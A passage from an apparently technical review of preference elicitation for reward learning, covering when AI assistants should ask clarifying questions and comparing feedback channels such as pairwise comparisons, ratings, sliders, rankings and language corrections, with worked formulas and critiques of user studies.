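The system then predicted 92.3% of participants' choices in four test pairs. Three of those pairs were fairly easy because they set its top recommendation against a vibration it predicted the person would like moderately or much less. Participants also tuned a favourite vibration by hand, and on average the learned model ranked this favourite above 81% of all possible settings. Zhang and colleagues see this as strong agreement. It is well above chance, but the model still rated nearly a fifth of the settings as better than the person's own choice.

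None of this shows whether 40 questions was the right number. Everyone answered all 40, and the researchers don't report how accurate the predictions would have been after 20 or 30. Stopping ten comparisons earlier would have saved about three minutes. The researchers also didn't model fatigue or use response times. But a fixed number makes methods easier to compare and lets people know how long the session will last.

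Zhang and colleagues also discuss an alternative to information gain that chooses pairs by how much they should improve the final recommendation. It finds a good vibration sooner, but it may use many comparisons on settings near the best one that people can hardly tell apart. Information gain covers more of the range. This helps if the choice changes later, for example because a phone maker caps the intensity, since the system already has data on what else the person likes. The researchers suggest starting with information gain and switching later, but they haven't tested this with people.

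### Assistants that can ask or go ahead

Language-model assistants given a vague request must also decide whether to ask a clarifying question or go ahead with their best guess. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how likely each possible meaning was, predict the answers to a question and calculate how much the final choice would improve. The assistant asked only if the improvement exceeded a fixed cost per question.

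They tested this on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In the games, the assistant earned a reward of 1 for identifying an animal or 10 for identifying a patient's disease. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of the two. For each cost, the researchers compared their method with the best result from the alternatives across nine settings.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
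|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

(The scores evidently combine several games. For an assistant that always asked five questions, raising the cost from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered the score by 5.5, not 0.5.)

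The method did best at low and moderate costs without any tuning, which is useful because a developer rarely knows the right confidence threshold in advance. At a cost of 0.20, it did worse than never asking. This shouldn't happen on average with accurate estimates, so the assistant probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, which may be part of the reason. The researchers chose the costs themselves and describe a constant cost per question as a simplification to be refined through research with users.

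Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, penalize messages by length when the assistant answers ambiguous questions. In their main comparison, assistant messages of up to 100 words and user messages of up to 50 carry no penalty. Beyond those limits, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. This discourages long questions but does not penalize short interruptions.

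Even so, the assistant's answers were about as good as those of two other versions, one that used information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, those versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the assistant did, and some of what they learned presumably made no difference to the answer.

In a second test, the assistant planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Satisfying every preference earned a score of 1, and each question lowered the score by 0.0005. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% of new users' preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44%. The researchers set the penalty very low because the methods they were comparing against ignored it, so the test is better evidence that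 the assistant chose its questions well than that it took people's time into account.

Corrections can also replace questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, whereas it rose with every other method. Relying on corrections makes sense for a trivia question, but if the assistant has already sent an email or bought a ticket, a correction may come too late.

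The cost of a question also depends on the situation. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, include a third option, which is to answer several interpretations at once. Someone who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won may mean the men's team or the women's, and the assistant can simply give both numbers. Their score is

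reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer)

with accuracy from 0 to 100. If resolving the ambiguity would raise accuracy by 30 points and α is 10, asking gains 20. If β is 0.5 and giving both numbers takes 12 extra words, that gains 24 and the user doesn't have to reply. For a driver listening to the answer, β might be higher and asking would be better.

Berant and colleagues put both prices in the assistant's instructions and trained it on simulated conversations that earned high rewards. It learned to adjust to the prices, including ones it hadn't seen in training, and improved in accuracy and reward. Models given the prices without this training did not adjust, even when they reasoned step by step. The researchers leave open how to find the right prices for a particular user.

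A description of the user may be easier for a model to act on than a number. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was working for either a supervisor or a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed. With the executive, it made less progress on its tasks (56% against 64.9%) but gained more per question (0.13% against 0.09%). The model evidently became more selective about asking questions, but an executive might not accept the loss of progress.

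These methods mostly treat the burden of a question as a single quantity. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the interruption when a question arrives, the time needed to answer it and the delay to the waiting task. In their setting, several AI agents share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. An agent can also search old records and withdraw its question if it finds the answer, in which case the person has been interrupted but doesn't have to reply.

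Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance. Eventually the agent should ask the person. An agent with other work may be better off asking earlier, since the person can reply while it carries on.

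Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another by competing for the person's attention. Across 864 artificial cases, it lowered total cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always right and that the chance of reaching them never changes, so the model leaves out fatigue. They also assume that someone has already set the cost of an interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that this cost may depend on the moment, citing earlier research on how badly timed interruptions disrupt people's work.

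*Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that a clarifying exchange makes users feel understood and therefore more willing to rely on the assistant, even when its recommendation violates what they asked for. If so, asking a question could make people less likely to notice a mistake, and none of these formulas includes that risk.

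## Comparisons, ratings, rankings and sliders

A system can calculate whether a question is worth asking, but its designer chooses the form of the answer. The person might pick the better of two clips, score a single clip, put several in order or move a slider. Some of these feedback channels allow many more answers than others. With N possible answers, one answer can carry at most log₂ N bits of information.

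| Channel | Clips to watch | Possible answers | Most that one answer can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison with "about equal" | 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Five-point rating | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| Slider with 21 positions | 2 | 21 | 4.39 bits |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 24 | 4.58 bits |

Real answers carry less information than the number of options allows, partly because people make mistakes. Suppose someone rates clips from 1 to 5, and their true opinion is equally likely to be any of the five scores. If they pick a neighbouring score 40% of the time, a rating carries about 1.1 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if they made no mistakes. Answers also carry less information when some are much more common than others. A rating may also partly reflect the person rather than the clip, since a 3 from a harsh judge can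 mean the same as a 4 from a lenient one.

### Comparisons and "about equal"

A single comparison doesn't show how strong a preference is. It also doesn't let people say that both clips are bad, as White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Early in training, when a robot mostly falls over, the system learns from a comparison only which fall was better.

An "about equal" button lets people report that a difference is small. One way to include it is to add a threshold δ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

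P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B))))

The formula for B swaps the two rewards, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, people call two clips "about equal" 46% of the time when the clips are equally good and 22% of the time when one is better by 2.

The tie button raises the maximum information in a comparison by 0.58 bits, but the actual gain can be much smaller. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to A being better than B by 2, worse by 2 and exactly as good. A plain comparison gives 0.32 bits of information about which is true, and a comparison with the button gives 0.39. The button may help more by sparing people from making up a preference. But a tired person can also press it to avoid deciding, and the system can't distinguish that from a real tie.

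### Sliders

A slider lets people show how much better one clip is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, tested one with a robot that serves drinks. The person watches two videos and moves the slider towards the one they prefer, and a longer move means a stronger preference. In the researchers' model, the person aims for

position = (R(A) − R(B)) / (α × largest gap)

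where the largest gap is the difference in reward between the best and worst behaviours for that person. The slider stops at 1 and −1, and α describes how readily the person goes all the way. If the largest gap is 10 and α is 0.7, a lead of 3.5 puts the slider halfway, and a lead of 7 or more puts it at the end. People use sliders differently, so the system has to learn α along with the weights. The model then adds a random error and rounds the position to the nearest step.

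Without that error, a slider would be far more informative than a comparison. A comparison rules out every set of weights that scores the chosen clip lower than the other, and a slider position short of its end also rules out every set that gets the size of the difference wrong.

But people don't place a slider very precisely. The slider moved in steps of 0.1, and after pilot trials the researchers set the standard deviation of people's errors to 0.35. If the positions people aim for cover the slider evenly, an answer with errors of that size carries about 0.9 of the 4.39 bits. A comparison with an "about equal" option carries about 0.7 bits under the same assumptions, so the slider's real advantage is much smaller than in the table.

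In the main simulations, which assumed a much smaller error of 0.1, the system learned faster from sliders. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the alignment between the learned and true weights (1 is a perfect match) was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with "about equal" comparisons. With random questions, it was 0.75 with sliders and 0.64 with the comparisons. Choosing questions by information gain therefore helped about as much as switching to sliders.

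Wilde and colleagues then compared the two methods in two online experiments, which Bıyık later included in his thesis. Participants watched videos of a Fetch robot and taught it which drink to bring, how fast to move and how to get past a pan. They answered ten questions with each method. The first experiment used random questions, and the second used questions chosen by information gain.

| Outcome | Random questions (18 people) | Information-gain questions (14 people) |
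|---|---|---|
| Predicting the person's answers to new questions | Slider better (p < 0.001) | Slider better (p < 0.001) |
| Rating of the robot's final behaviour | "About equal" slightly ahead, not significant | Slider slightly ahead, not significant |
| Ease of answering | "About equal" easier (p < 0.01) | "About equal" easier (p < 0.01) |
| How well people could express themselves | No significant difference | No significant difference |

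The new questions in this test also used sliders, which may have favoured the slider. People were no happier with the robot's final behaviour, although the researchers suspect that the task was too simple to show a difference. They argue that faster learning outweighs the small loss of ease. That depends on how long the answers take, because at 0.9 bits against 0.7, the slider loses its advantage once an answer takes about a third longer.

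### Ratings

To rate a clip, a person needs to watch only that clip. The simplest way to use ratings is to train the reward model to predict them, but this treats a 4 from one person as equal to a 4 from anyone else.

White and colleagues instead set the boundaries between scores according to how each person uses them. The reward model estimates a reward for every clip the person has rated, and the system rescales these estimates to run from 0 to 1 and sorts them. If the person has called seven clips "bad" and three "good", the boundary goes between the seventh and eighth lowest. Training then adjusts the reward model to bring the clips on each side of the boundary into line with the person's ratings. With only two possible ratings and a boundary b, their formula reduces to

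P(person says "good") = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − b)))

where R is the rescaled reward and k reflects how consistent the person is. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed standard in place of the second clip. (The paper describes the probability of each rating as highest in the middle of its range. That isn't true of the lowest and highest ratings, so with two ratings it is true of neither.)

Harsh judges do no harm under this method if they stay equally harsh. Drift is harder to deal with, because if a person's standard loosens, a mediocre late clip gets the same rating as a good early one. Bing's judges gave higher scores as their sessions went on. Bıyık expects ratings to be noisier than comparisons because rating consistently requires people to remember everything they have seen so far. In his simulations with both channels, he assumed, without measuring it, that ratings had five times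 as much noise.

White and colleagues' user study had 20 participants. Seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a simulated swimmer, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. The two sessions were in random order, with a ten-minute break between them.

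Participants averaged 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. For the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. But a comparison covers two clips, so participants got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. Ratings were quicker because people had less to watch for each answer.

In the questionnaires, participants found comparing more demanding and difficult than rating, and it left them feeling more insecure and discouraged. They felt more successful when rating but liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

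The robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or somewhat better, though White and colleagues report no significance tests. In the cheetah and swimmer tasks, ratings stay ahead of comparisons, but this is weak evidence because the results cover only the three best participants and leave out the failures. One participant's ratings produced a cheetah that scored below −10, while most other runs ended above 20. For the backflip, the researchers judged the best result from each method by eye and preferred the one from ratings.

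A two-way rating carries at most 1 bit, so the study didn't use the main advantage shown in the table. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated cheetah clips on scales of two to eight scores, with three runs per scale. Three to seven scores worked better than two or eight. With simulated ratings, more scores helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one, possibly because of where the researchers had set the boundaries between scores. Bıyık warns that extra categories make rating harder and the answers less reliable. In his exoskeleton experiment, he used four categories and defined each in words, from gaits the wearer never wanted to repeat to gaits they would happily use for a long time.

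The exoskeleton wearers rated each gait and could also say whether it was better than the previous one. The comparison didn't require another walk, because the wearer had just tried the other gait. This design seems sensible whenever trying an option is tiring or uncomfortable and answering is quick.

Ratings become less informative as a robot improves. If 90% of clips are rated "good", a rating with two options carries at most 0.47 bits of information. A comparison can still distinguish two good clips if the person sees a difference. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons later to refine what the system has learned.

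### Rankings and best–worst choices

A system can treat a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the standard formula for this, the Plackett–Luce model, gives the correct order a probability of

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

Even when each option is clearly better than the next, people get the whole order right only about half the time. Longer lists are harder because they contain more pairs (four options form 6 pairs and ten form 45) and because adding options tends to bring neighbours closer in value.

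Best–worst choice avoids some of this difficulty. The person picks the best and worst of four options, which settles five of the six pairs and leaves open only the order of the middle two. A full ranking adds that order, which provides at most 1 bit of information, and the two options are often close. With five options, a best–worst answer settles seven of the ten pairs, but with ten options, only 17 of 45. The system shouldn't treat these pairs as independent answers, since one mistake about the best of four options can make three pairs wrong.

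Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, compared rankings with two other channels. Fifty online workers judged job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. The researchers gave them a description of someone else's preferences to follow, so that there was a known standard for the results. The workers spent one minute on each channel:

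- Comparing: the better of two offers stayed on, and the worker compared it with a new one.
- Ranking: the worker inserted each new offer into a growing list.
- Clustering: the worker marked one offer as the best and sorted the others into a better and a worse group.

In one minute, the workers answered about 15 comparisons, or 8 to 10 rankings or clusterings. If a worker starts by ordering two offers and then adds one offer at a time to the ranking, 8 to 10 answers can provide 18 to 25 bits in total, compared with 15 bits from the comparisons. But in practice, comparisons, rankings and clusterings all led to offers of similar quality.

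Most workers found the effort acceptable for every channel, though slightly more said that ranking took too much effort. They were most likely to feel that the system understood them when they made comparisons. Yet when Zintgraf and colleagues asked which channel they would want in a real decision tool, the workers put ranking first most often and clustering last. The researchers suggest that people liked having control and seeing a new offer next to the earlier ones.

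Ranking clearly beat comparing in the researchers' simulations, but the two gave similar results with people. This may be because the simulated users judged every item on the list again whenever a new one arrived. Each judgment had fresh errors, so a single answer also gave the system new information about the earlier items. A person who adds a new job offer to a ranked list probably doesn't reconsider all the others.

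Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the system with two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam. The experts chose among 75 traffic-control settings for a busy area, each with 11 measures of delays and queues, and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel used first | Comparing | Ranking |
| Comparisons | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Rankings | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |
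| Preferred channel | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts took longer with whichever method they used first, so their times don't show whether ranking or comparing is faster. They arrived at the same setting when ranking but at different settings when comparing. That agreement is encouraging for ranking, but with two people it could easily be a coincidence.

### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing many video clips at once. A circular chart arranges the clips by similarity. The person selects two groups, looks through the clips, removes any that don't belong and says which group is closer to the behaviour they want.

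The system turns this answer into ordinary pairwise labels. If one group has five clips and the other eight, it draws eight pairs in which every clip appears at least once. Kompatscher and colleagues tried all 40 possible pairs, but the trained robots often got stuck at mediocre behaviour.

Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work tried both this interface and ordinary comparisons. After half an hour of training, they had 21 minutes with each tool to give feedback that would teach a one-legged robot to move to the right. The new interface produced 86.7% more labels, and 10.8% of its labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary comparisons. Robots trained with the new interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with ordinary comparisons.

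The new interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions. If the two tools were equally good, one of them would still win at least seven of ten sessions about a third of the time, and Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. The 86.7% figure refers to labels, not decisions. Eight labels from one judgement about two groups carry less information than eight separate judgements, because one mistake can affect all eight labels.

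Participants found the new interface more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The participant who trained the best robot called it "more cognitively demanding". The researchers say it works best with fewer than 200 clips and with users who are well trained and able to concentrate. It might suit a specialist training a robot, but probably not someone setting one up at home.

The abstract reports a 69% increase in the trained robots' reward, but this figure comes from simulations. The simulated users chose which groups to compare by looking at the true rewards, which a real person can only estimate from the videos. They also produced more labels than the simulated users who compared single pairs. When both kinds of simulated users gave the same number of labels, the advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078).

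### Scores and preferences for chatbot answers

Developers of language models usually collect preferences rather than scores because they assume that people give preferences more reliably. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this assumption in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 conversations, each with two possible chatbot answers. The annotators scored single answers from 1 to 5. At another time, they compared the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or neither and saying whether the difference was small or large. Two people judged each item in both formats.

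To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev also subtracted one answer's score from the other's to get a preference.

| Agreement between two annotators | Single scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| On the score, or on the direction and size of the preference (weighted kappa) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference, or both had none | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one had none | 86% | 81% |

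Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preferences were of higher quality or easier to give than scores. The differences were small, with some favoring preferences and others favoring scores. However, each preference takes one answer instead of the two needed for scores.

When the same person judged the same pair in both formats, the two verdicts matched only 60% of the time, about as often as verdicts from two different people. The researchers suggest that the formats measure related but different things. Some of the mismatch may be inconsistency, since people can also change their answers when asked the same question twice in the same format.

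The two formats also produced strong disagreement on mostly different items, with an overlap of about 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same items. A developer therefore can't assume that an item is hopelessly ambiguous just because annotators disagree about it in one format. But combining all the scores and preferences for the disputed items didn't produce clear labels.

### Which channel yields more per minute

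The time an answer takes includes watching as well as deciding:

bits per minute = 60 × bits per answer / (seconds watching + seconds deciding)

Short rankings and best–worst choices yield more information per minute than pairwise comparisons when watching takes most of the time. Four ten-second clips take 40 seconds to watch, whether the person compares them in two pairs or picks the best and the worst of the four. The two comparisons give at most 2 bits, while a best–worst choice gives at most 3.58, provided the person can remember all four clips. With still pictures, deciding takes a larger share of the time. In the Active-MoSH user study, ranking everything shown took about four times as long as choosing between two pictures. At that pace, even an error-free ranking of four would give hardly more information per minute than pairwise comparisons.

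Sliders also make more sense with long clips. If placing a slider takes four seconds longer than pressing a key, it adds less than a fifth to the time needed to compare two ten-second videos. For two pictures that a person can compare in three seconds, it more than doubles the time, which cancels out the slider's small advantage in information. An "about equal" button adds very little time and makes answering easier, so it is a reasonable default for comparisons.

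Ratings yield more information per minute than comparisons while the quality of the clips still varies widely. At the speeds that White and colleagues measured, two-way ratings can carry up to 14 bits a minute and plain comparisons up to 8.7. Once about 85% of clips get the same rating, comparisons yield more, as long as people can still see a difference between the clips. A scale with more scores may postpone this switch, provided people can use the extra scores consistently.

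## Short language corrections as a training signal

A person who picks the better of two clips of a robot, or rates a clip 2 out of 5, can't say what the robot did wrong. If they could type "move farther from the stove", the robot would learn what to change and in which direction, and the person would have to watch only one clip. Researchers call such corrections comparative language feedback.

A correction can also carry more information than a choice between two clips. If a robot's behaviour can vary in three ways, each in two directions, there are six possible corrections, so a correction can carry up to 2.58 bits. People can phrase each correction in hundreds of ways, but the different phrasings add no information if the requested change is the same.

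### Turning a sentence into a direction

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to learn rewards from short language corrections. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a rule for choosing which clip to show.

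The method uses two encoders, neural networks that turn their input into a list of numbers. One encoder takes a trajectory, the record of what the robot sensed and did at each moment, and maps it to a point in a space with many dimensions. The other starts from T5, a language model trained on general text, and turns a sentence into an arrow in the same space. After training, the arrow for "move farther from the stove" should point from trajectories near the stove to trajectories farther away.

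Each training example consists of two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence that describes how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" is a correct label whenever B is faster, even if everyone would prefer A. If φ(A) and φ(B) are the two points and ψ is the arrow, then

alignment loss = log(1 + exp(−ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A))))

The dot product after the minus sign is positive when the arrow points roughly from A towards B and negative when it points the other way. A product of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a product of −2 gives 2.13, so training adjusts the points and arrows until they agree. An extra term keeps the points within about 1 unit of the centre of the space and the arrows about 1 unit long. This stops the networks from reducing the loss by making every number larger, but it also makes it hard to distinguish "a bit farther" from "much farther", since both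 arrows have about the same length.

Hirota and colleagues tested the encoders on two simulated robot arms, one lifting a cube and the other pressing a button. The arrows pointed the right way for 84.9% and 82.9% of the test examples, compared with about 76% and 73% without further training of T5. Even the better encoders got the direction wrong for about one in six correct descriptions, an error that can't happen when a person presses a key to choose a clip.

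The simplest use of the arrows is to improve one trajectory step by step. The robot shows a trajectory, the person types a correction, and the system searches a fixed collection for a trajectory that differs in the requested direction. In simulation, this improved the robot's behaviour but on average did not reach the best available trajectory. Each step ignores earlier corrections, so if the person asks for more speed and then asks the robot to avoid the stove, the second request can bring back a slow path. The system has to learn a reward to combine the corrections.

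### Turning directions into a reward

The system adds the arrow to the point for the trajectory it has shown, which gives φ + ψ. This point represents an imagined trajectory with the requested improvement, and the robot never has to perform it. The system then treats the correction as if the person had compared the two trajectories and chosen the improved one. With R as the learned reward, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

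P(improved over shown) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(φ + ψ) − R(φ))))

The researchers also draw an inference from what the person did not say. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked the robot to speed up or to grasp the spoon better. By choosing the stove, they suggest that this change would help more than the others. The system therefore picks other sentences from its collection, adds their arrows to the same starting point, and assumes that the person would prefer the requested improvement to each alternative. For one correction,

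reward loss = −log P(improved over shown) − δ × average of log P(improved over alternative)

and training minimises the average over all the corrections so far. The constant δ sets how much weight the system gives to the unsaid alternatives. Yang and colleagues had no such constant, which amounts to setting it to 1.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of distance from the stove and speed, and each correction adds one unit of what the owner asks for. The owner has said "move farther from the stove". The table compares two possible owners.

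| Value of one unit to the owner | Chance of preferring more distance to no change | Chance of preferring more distance to more speed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 2, speed 0.5 | 88% | 82% |
| Distance 2, speed 3 | 88% | 27% |

The correction alone fits both owners equally well. But the owner didn't ask for more speed, and that favours the one who cares more about distance by about three to one. In the simulations, the full loss worked better than either part alone.

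Those simulations suited the method, however, because the simulated users were most likely to mention whichever feature offered the largest gain in reward, as the inference assumes. A real person may mention whatever they noticed last or find easiest to put into words. They may also leave out speed because the robot is already moving at the right speed. If the reward were a plain weighted sum, the method would wrongly infer that they care little about speed. The researchers instead use a neural network for the reward, which can learn that going faster is an improvement only up to a point, though it may need many corrections.

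### Ten people and a kitchen robot

In Hirota and colleagues' main comparison, ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a wall while avoiding a pan on a stove. Each person answered 20 queries by typing a correction to one trajectory and 20 by choosing between two trajectories. The system selected trajectories at random for both methods, and half the participants started with each method. After every five queries, participants rated the trajectory that the system currently ranked highest.

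Language took 11.3% less time per query on average, including the typing. Participants also gave the robot's learned behaviour better ratings over the session as a whole, measured by the area under the curve of ratings (p < 0.05). In the survey afterwards, language scored 23.9% higher on average. But the survey questions behind this figure concerned how quickly the robot adapted, whether people noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their experience and trust. None asked about mental effort or frustration. The survey came closest to measuring burden when it asked which aspects of each method people found satisfactory:

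| Aspect | Language | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

More people found choosing convenient, even though it took longer. Hirota and colleagues suggest that choosing between two options is easier than giving a sentence. But a difference of two people is weak evidence in a study of ten.

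Language also saved less time than the reduction in video would suggest. Participants watched half as many trajectories when they used language, so thinking of and typing a correction must have used up much of the time saved. With the one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used, there would be little viewing time to save, and typing would probably take longer than choosing between clips. Speaking could be faster. The time per query varied more with language, partly because some people wrote long sentences.

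Several features of the study favoured language corrections over choices between trajectories. The same ten people had just done a session of step-by-step improvement, so they had practised giving corrections but not choosing between trajectories. The instructions suggested phrases such as "move faster" and "avoid the pan better", which matched the features in the training data. For the choices, participants compared random pairs and could not answer "about equal". Better-chosen pairs and a tie button might well have reduced language's lead. Since the instructions told everyone to get the spoon and avoid the pan, participants were free to differ mainly in the speed they preferred.

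Hirota and colleagues then tested whether choosing the trajectories by information gain would help. Another ten people gave language corrections to both random and actively chosen trajectories. Active selection scored 8.31% higher in the survey, but the area under the ratings curve did not differ significantly between the two methods. The researchers attribute this to the small collection, which had 32 trajectories for 20 queries. If the system never repeated a trajectory, a random selection of 20 would on average share 12 or 13 with the active selection. In simulations with hundreds of trajectories, the system learned faster with active selection.

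### The work before the first correction

Before anyone could correct the kitchen robot, the researchers had to record 321 trajectories and prepare 496 sentences, using a language model to expand their list. They generated the training labels from three features they had defined by hand: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. They recorded the 32 trajectories for the user studies separately.

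Suppose each of the 321 trajectories took a minute to record and a user took 20 seconds to choose between two trajectories. Language would then save each user about 45 seconds over 20 queries, so the developer would need more than 400 users to offset the recording time alone. The extra work may still be worthwhile, since the developer is paid for it, the same encoders can serve every user, and users may get a better robot from the same number of queries. It makes less sense for a robot that only one household will use, unless the developer can reuse encoders from similar kitchens.

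This preparation also limits what people can usefully say. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the model is restricted to feedback about objects it saw in training. If the training data contain no kettle, the language encoder still produces an arrow for "stay away from the kettle", but the arrow may not point away from kettles. Remarks such as "Be careful around that stove" are ambiguous, because the person could want the robot to move more slowly, keep farther away or lift its arm higher. The training sentences also describe one change at a time, so the method isn't designed for combined requests such as "go faster and stay farther from the pan".

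### Giving a reason for a choice

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to choose between two options and give a reason. In their main task, a person chooses between two mushrooms that can differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell, then says which of these features mattered.

The system learns partly from judgements about individual features, such as which mushroom has the better colour. It assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of rewards for the features and minimises

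loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on single features

Both losses use the Bradley–Terry formula, and the researchers set β to 0.5.

The system also infers that any feature the person doesn't mention made no difference to the choice. Suppose someone prefers a green mushroom to a heavier red one and says that colour mattered. The system adds an invented comparison in which the green mushroom is the heavier one, and assumes that the person would still choose it. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions only colour, there are 32 ways to swap or keep the other five, so one answer becomes 32 training examples. The chosen mushroom is heavier in half of them and lighter in the other half, so weight can't explain the choice and its estimated importance is pushed towards zero.

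All 32 examples depend on one explanation. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair. If someone ignores the difference between a neutral and a pleasant smell, none of the examples imply that they would also ignore a bad one.

In simulations with perfect answers, this method needed fewer questions than ordinary comparisons to learn accurate rewards. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also outperformed ordinary comparisons on a flight-booking task that used descriptions written by real people, such as "american or delta prefered", although the answers to the comparisons were simulated.

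### What the explanations cost

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and assigned 12 to each of three kinds of query. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the third described which features mattered as well. Everyone answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions.

The queries with descriptions produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. The table compares the two longer kinds of query with simple choices.

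| Measure | Comparing the features | Adding a description |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of describing preferences | Harder (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| Frustration | Higher (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Time on the task | Longer (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Neither group differed significantly from the first in how accurately people felt they could communicate their choice. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on every feature.

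This is encouraging, but each group had only 12 people. A study of that size would probably detect a difference of one standard deviation, but it would miss a difference half as large about two times in three. The result is also a little odd. The paper describes the third kind of query as including the feature comparisons, so people who also had to write a description should have needed more time. Perhaps they compared only the features they had mentioned, which would explain why the extra work was so small.

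### When silence is misleading

The researchers gave participants reward functions to use instead of their own taste in mushrooms, and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score so they could see which features counted. This lets the researchers check what the system learned, but it also removes many of the reasons people leave things out of their feedback. Someone with a new kitchen robot has no reward function to consult and may not know why they prefer one path until they have seen several.

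Suppose a robot's owner chooses a path that scores 2 higher for staying farther from the stove and 1 higher for being quieter, but mentions only the stove. The system invents a pair with the noise levels swapped and assumes that the owner would still choose the path farther from the stove. That path now leads by only 1, so the owner would choose it 73% of the time. If the noise difference had been worth 2, the owner would choose each path half the time. If it had been worth 3, the invented label would be wrong 73% of the time.

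People also leave out what they take for granted. Someone watching a robot carry a knife may say "move faster" because it hasn't occurred to them that the robot might point the blade at a child. Under Hirota and colleagues' loss, this would count as evidence that more speed is a better improvement than any safety correction in the collection. That inference is correct if the robot is already holding the knife safely. But if the person didn't notice the blade, the system learns to undervalue safety, which matters far more than speed.

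A designer could give these inferences less weight, for example by lowering δ. The system could also show a person one of the invented pairs. If the owner still chooses the path farther from the stove after the noise levels have been swapped, they probably didn't mention noise because it didn't affect their choice. This check would take one extra comparison, so the system could save it for features where a mistake would be serious.

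### Combining corrections with actions

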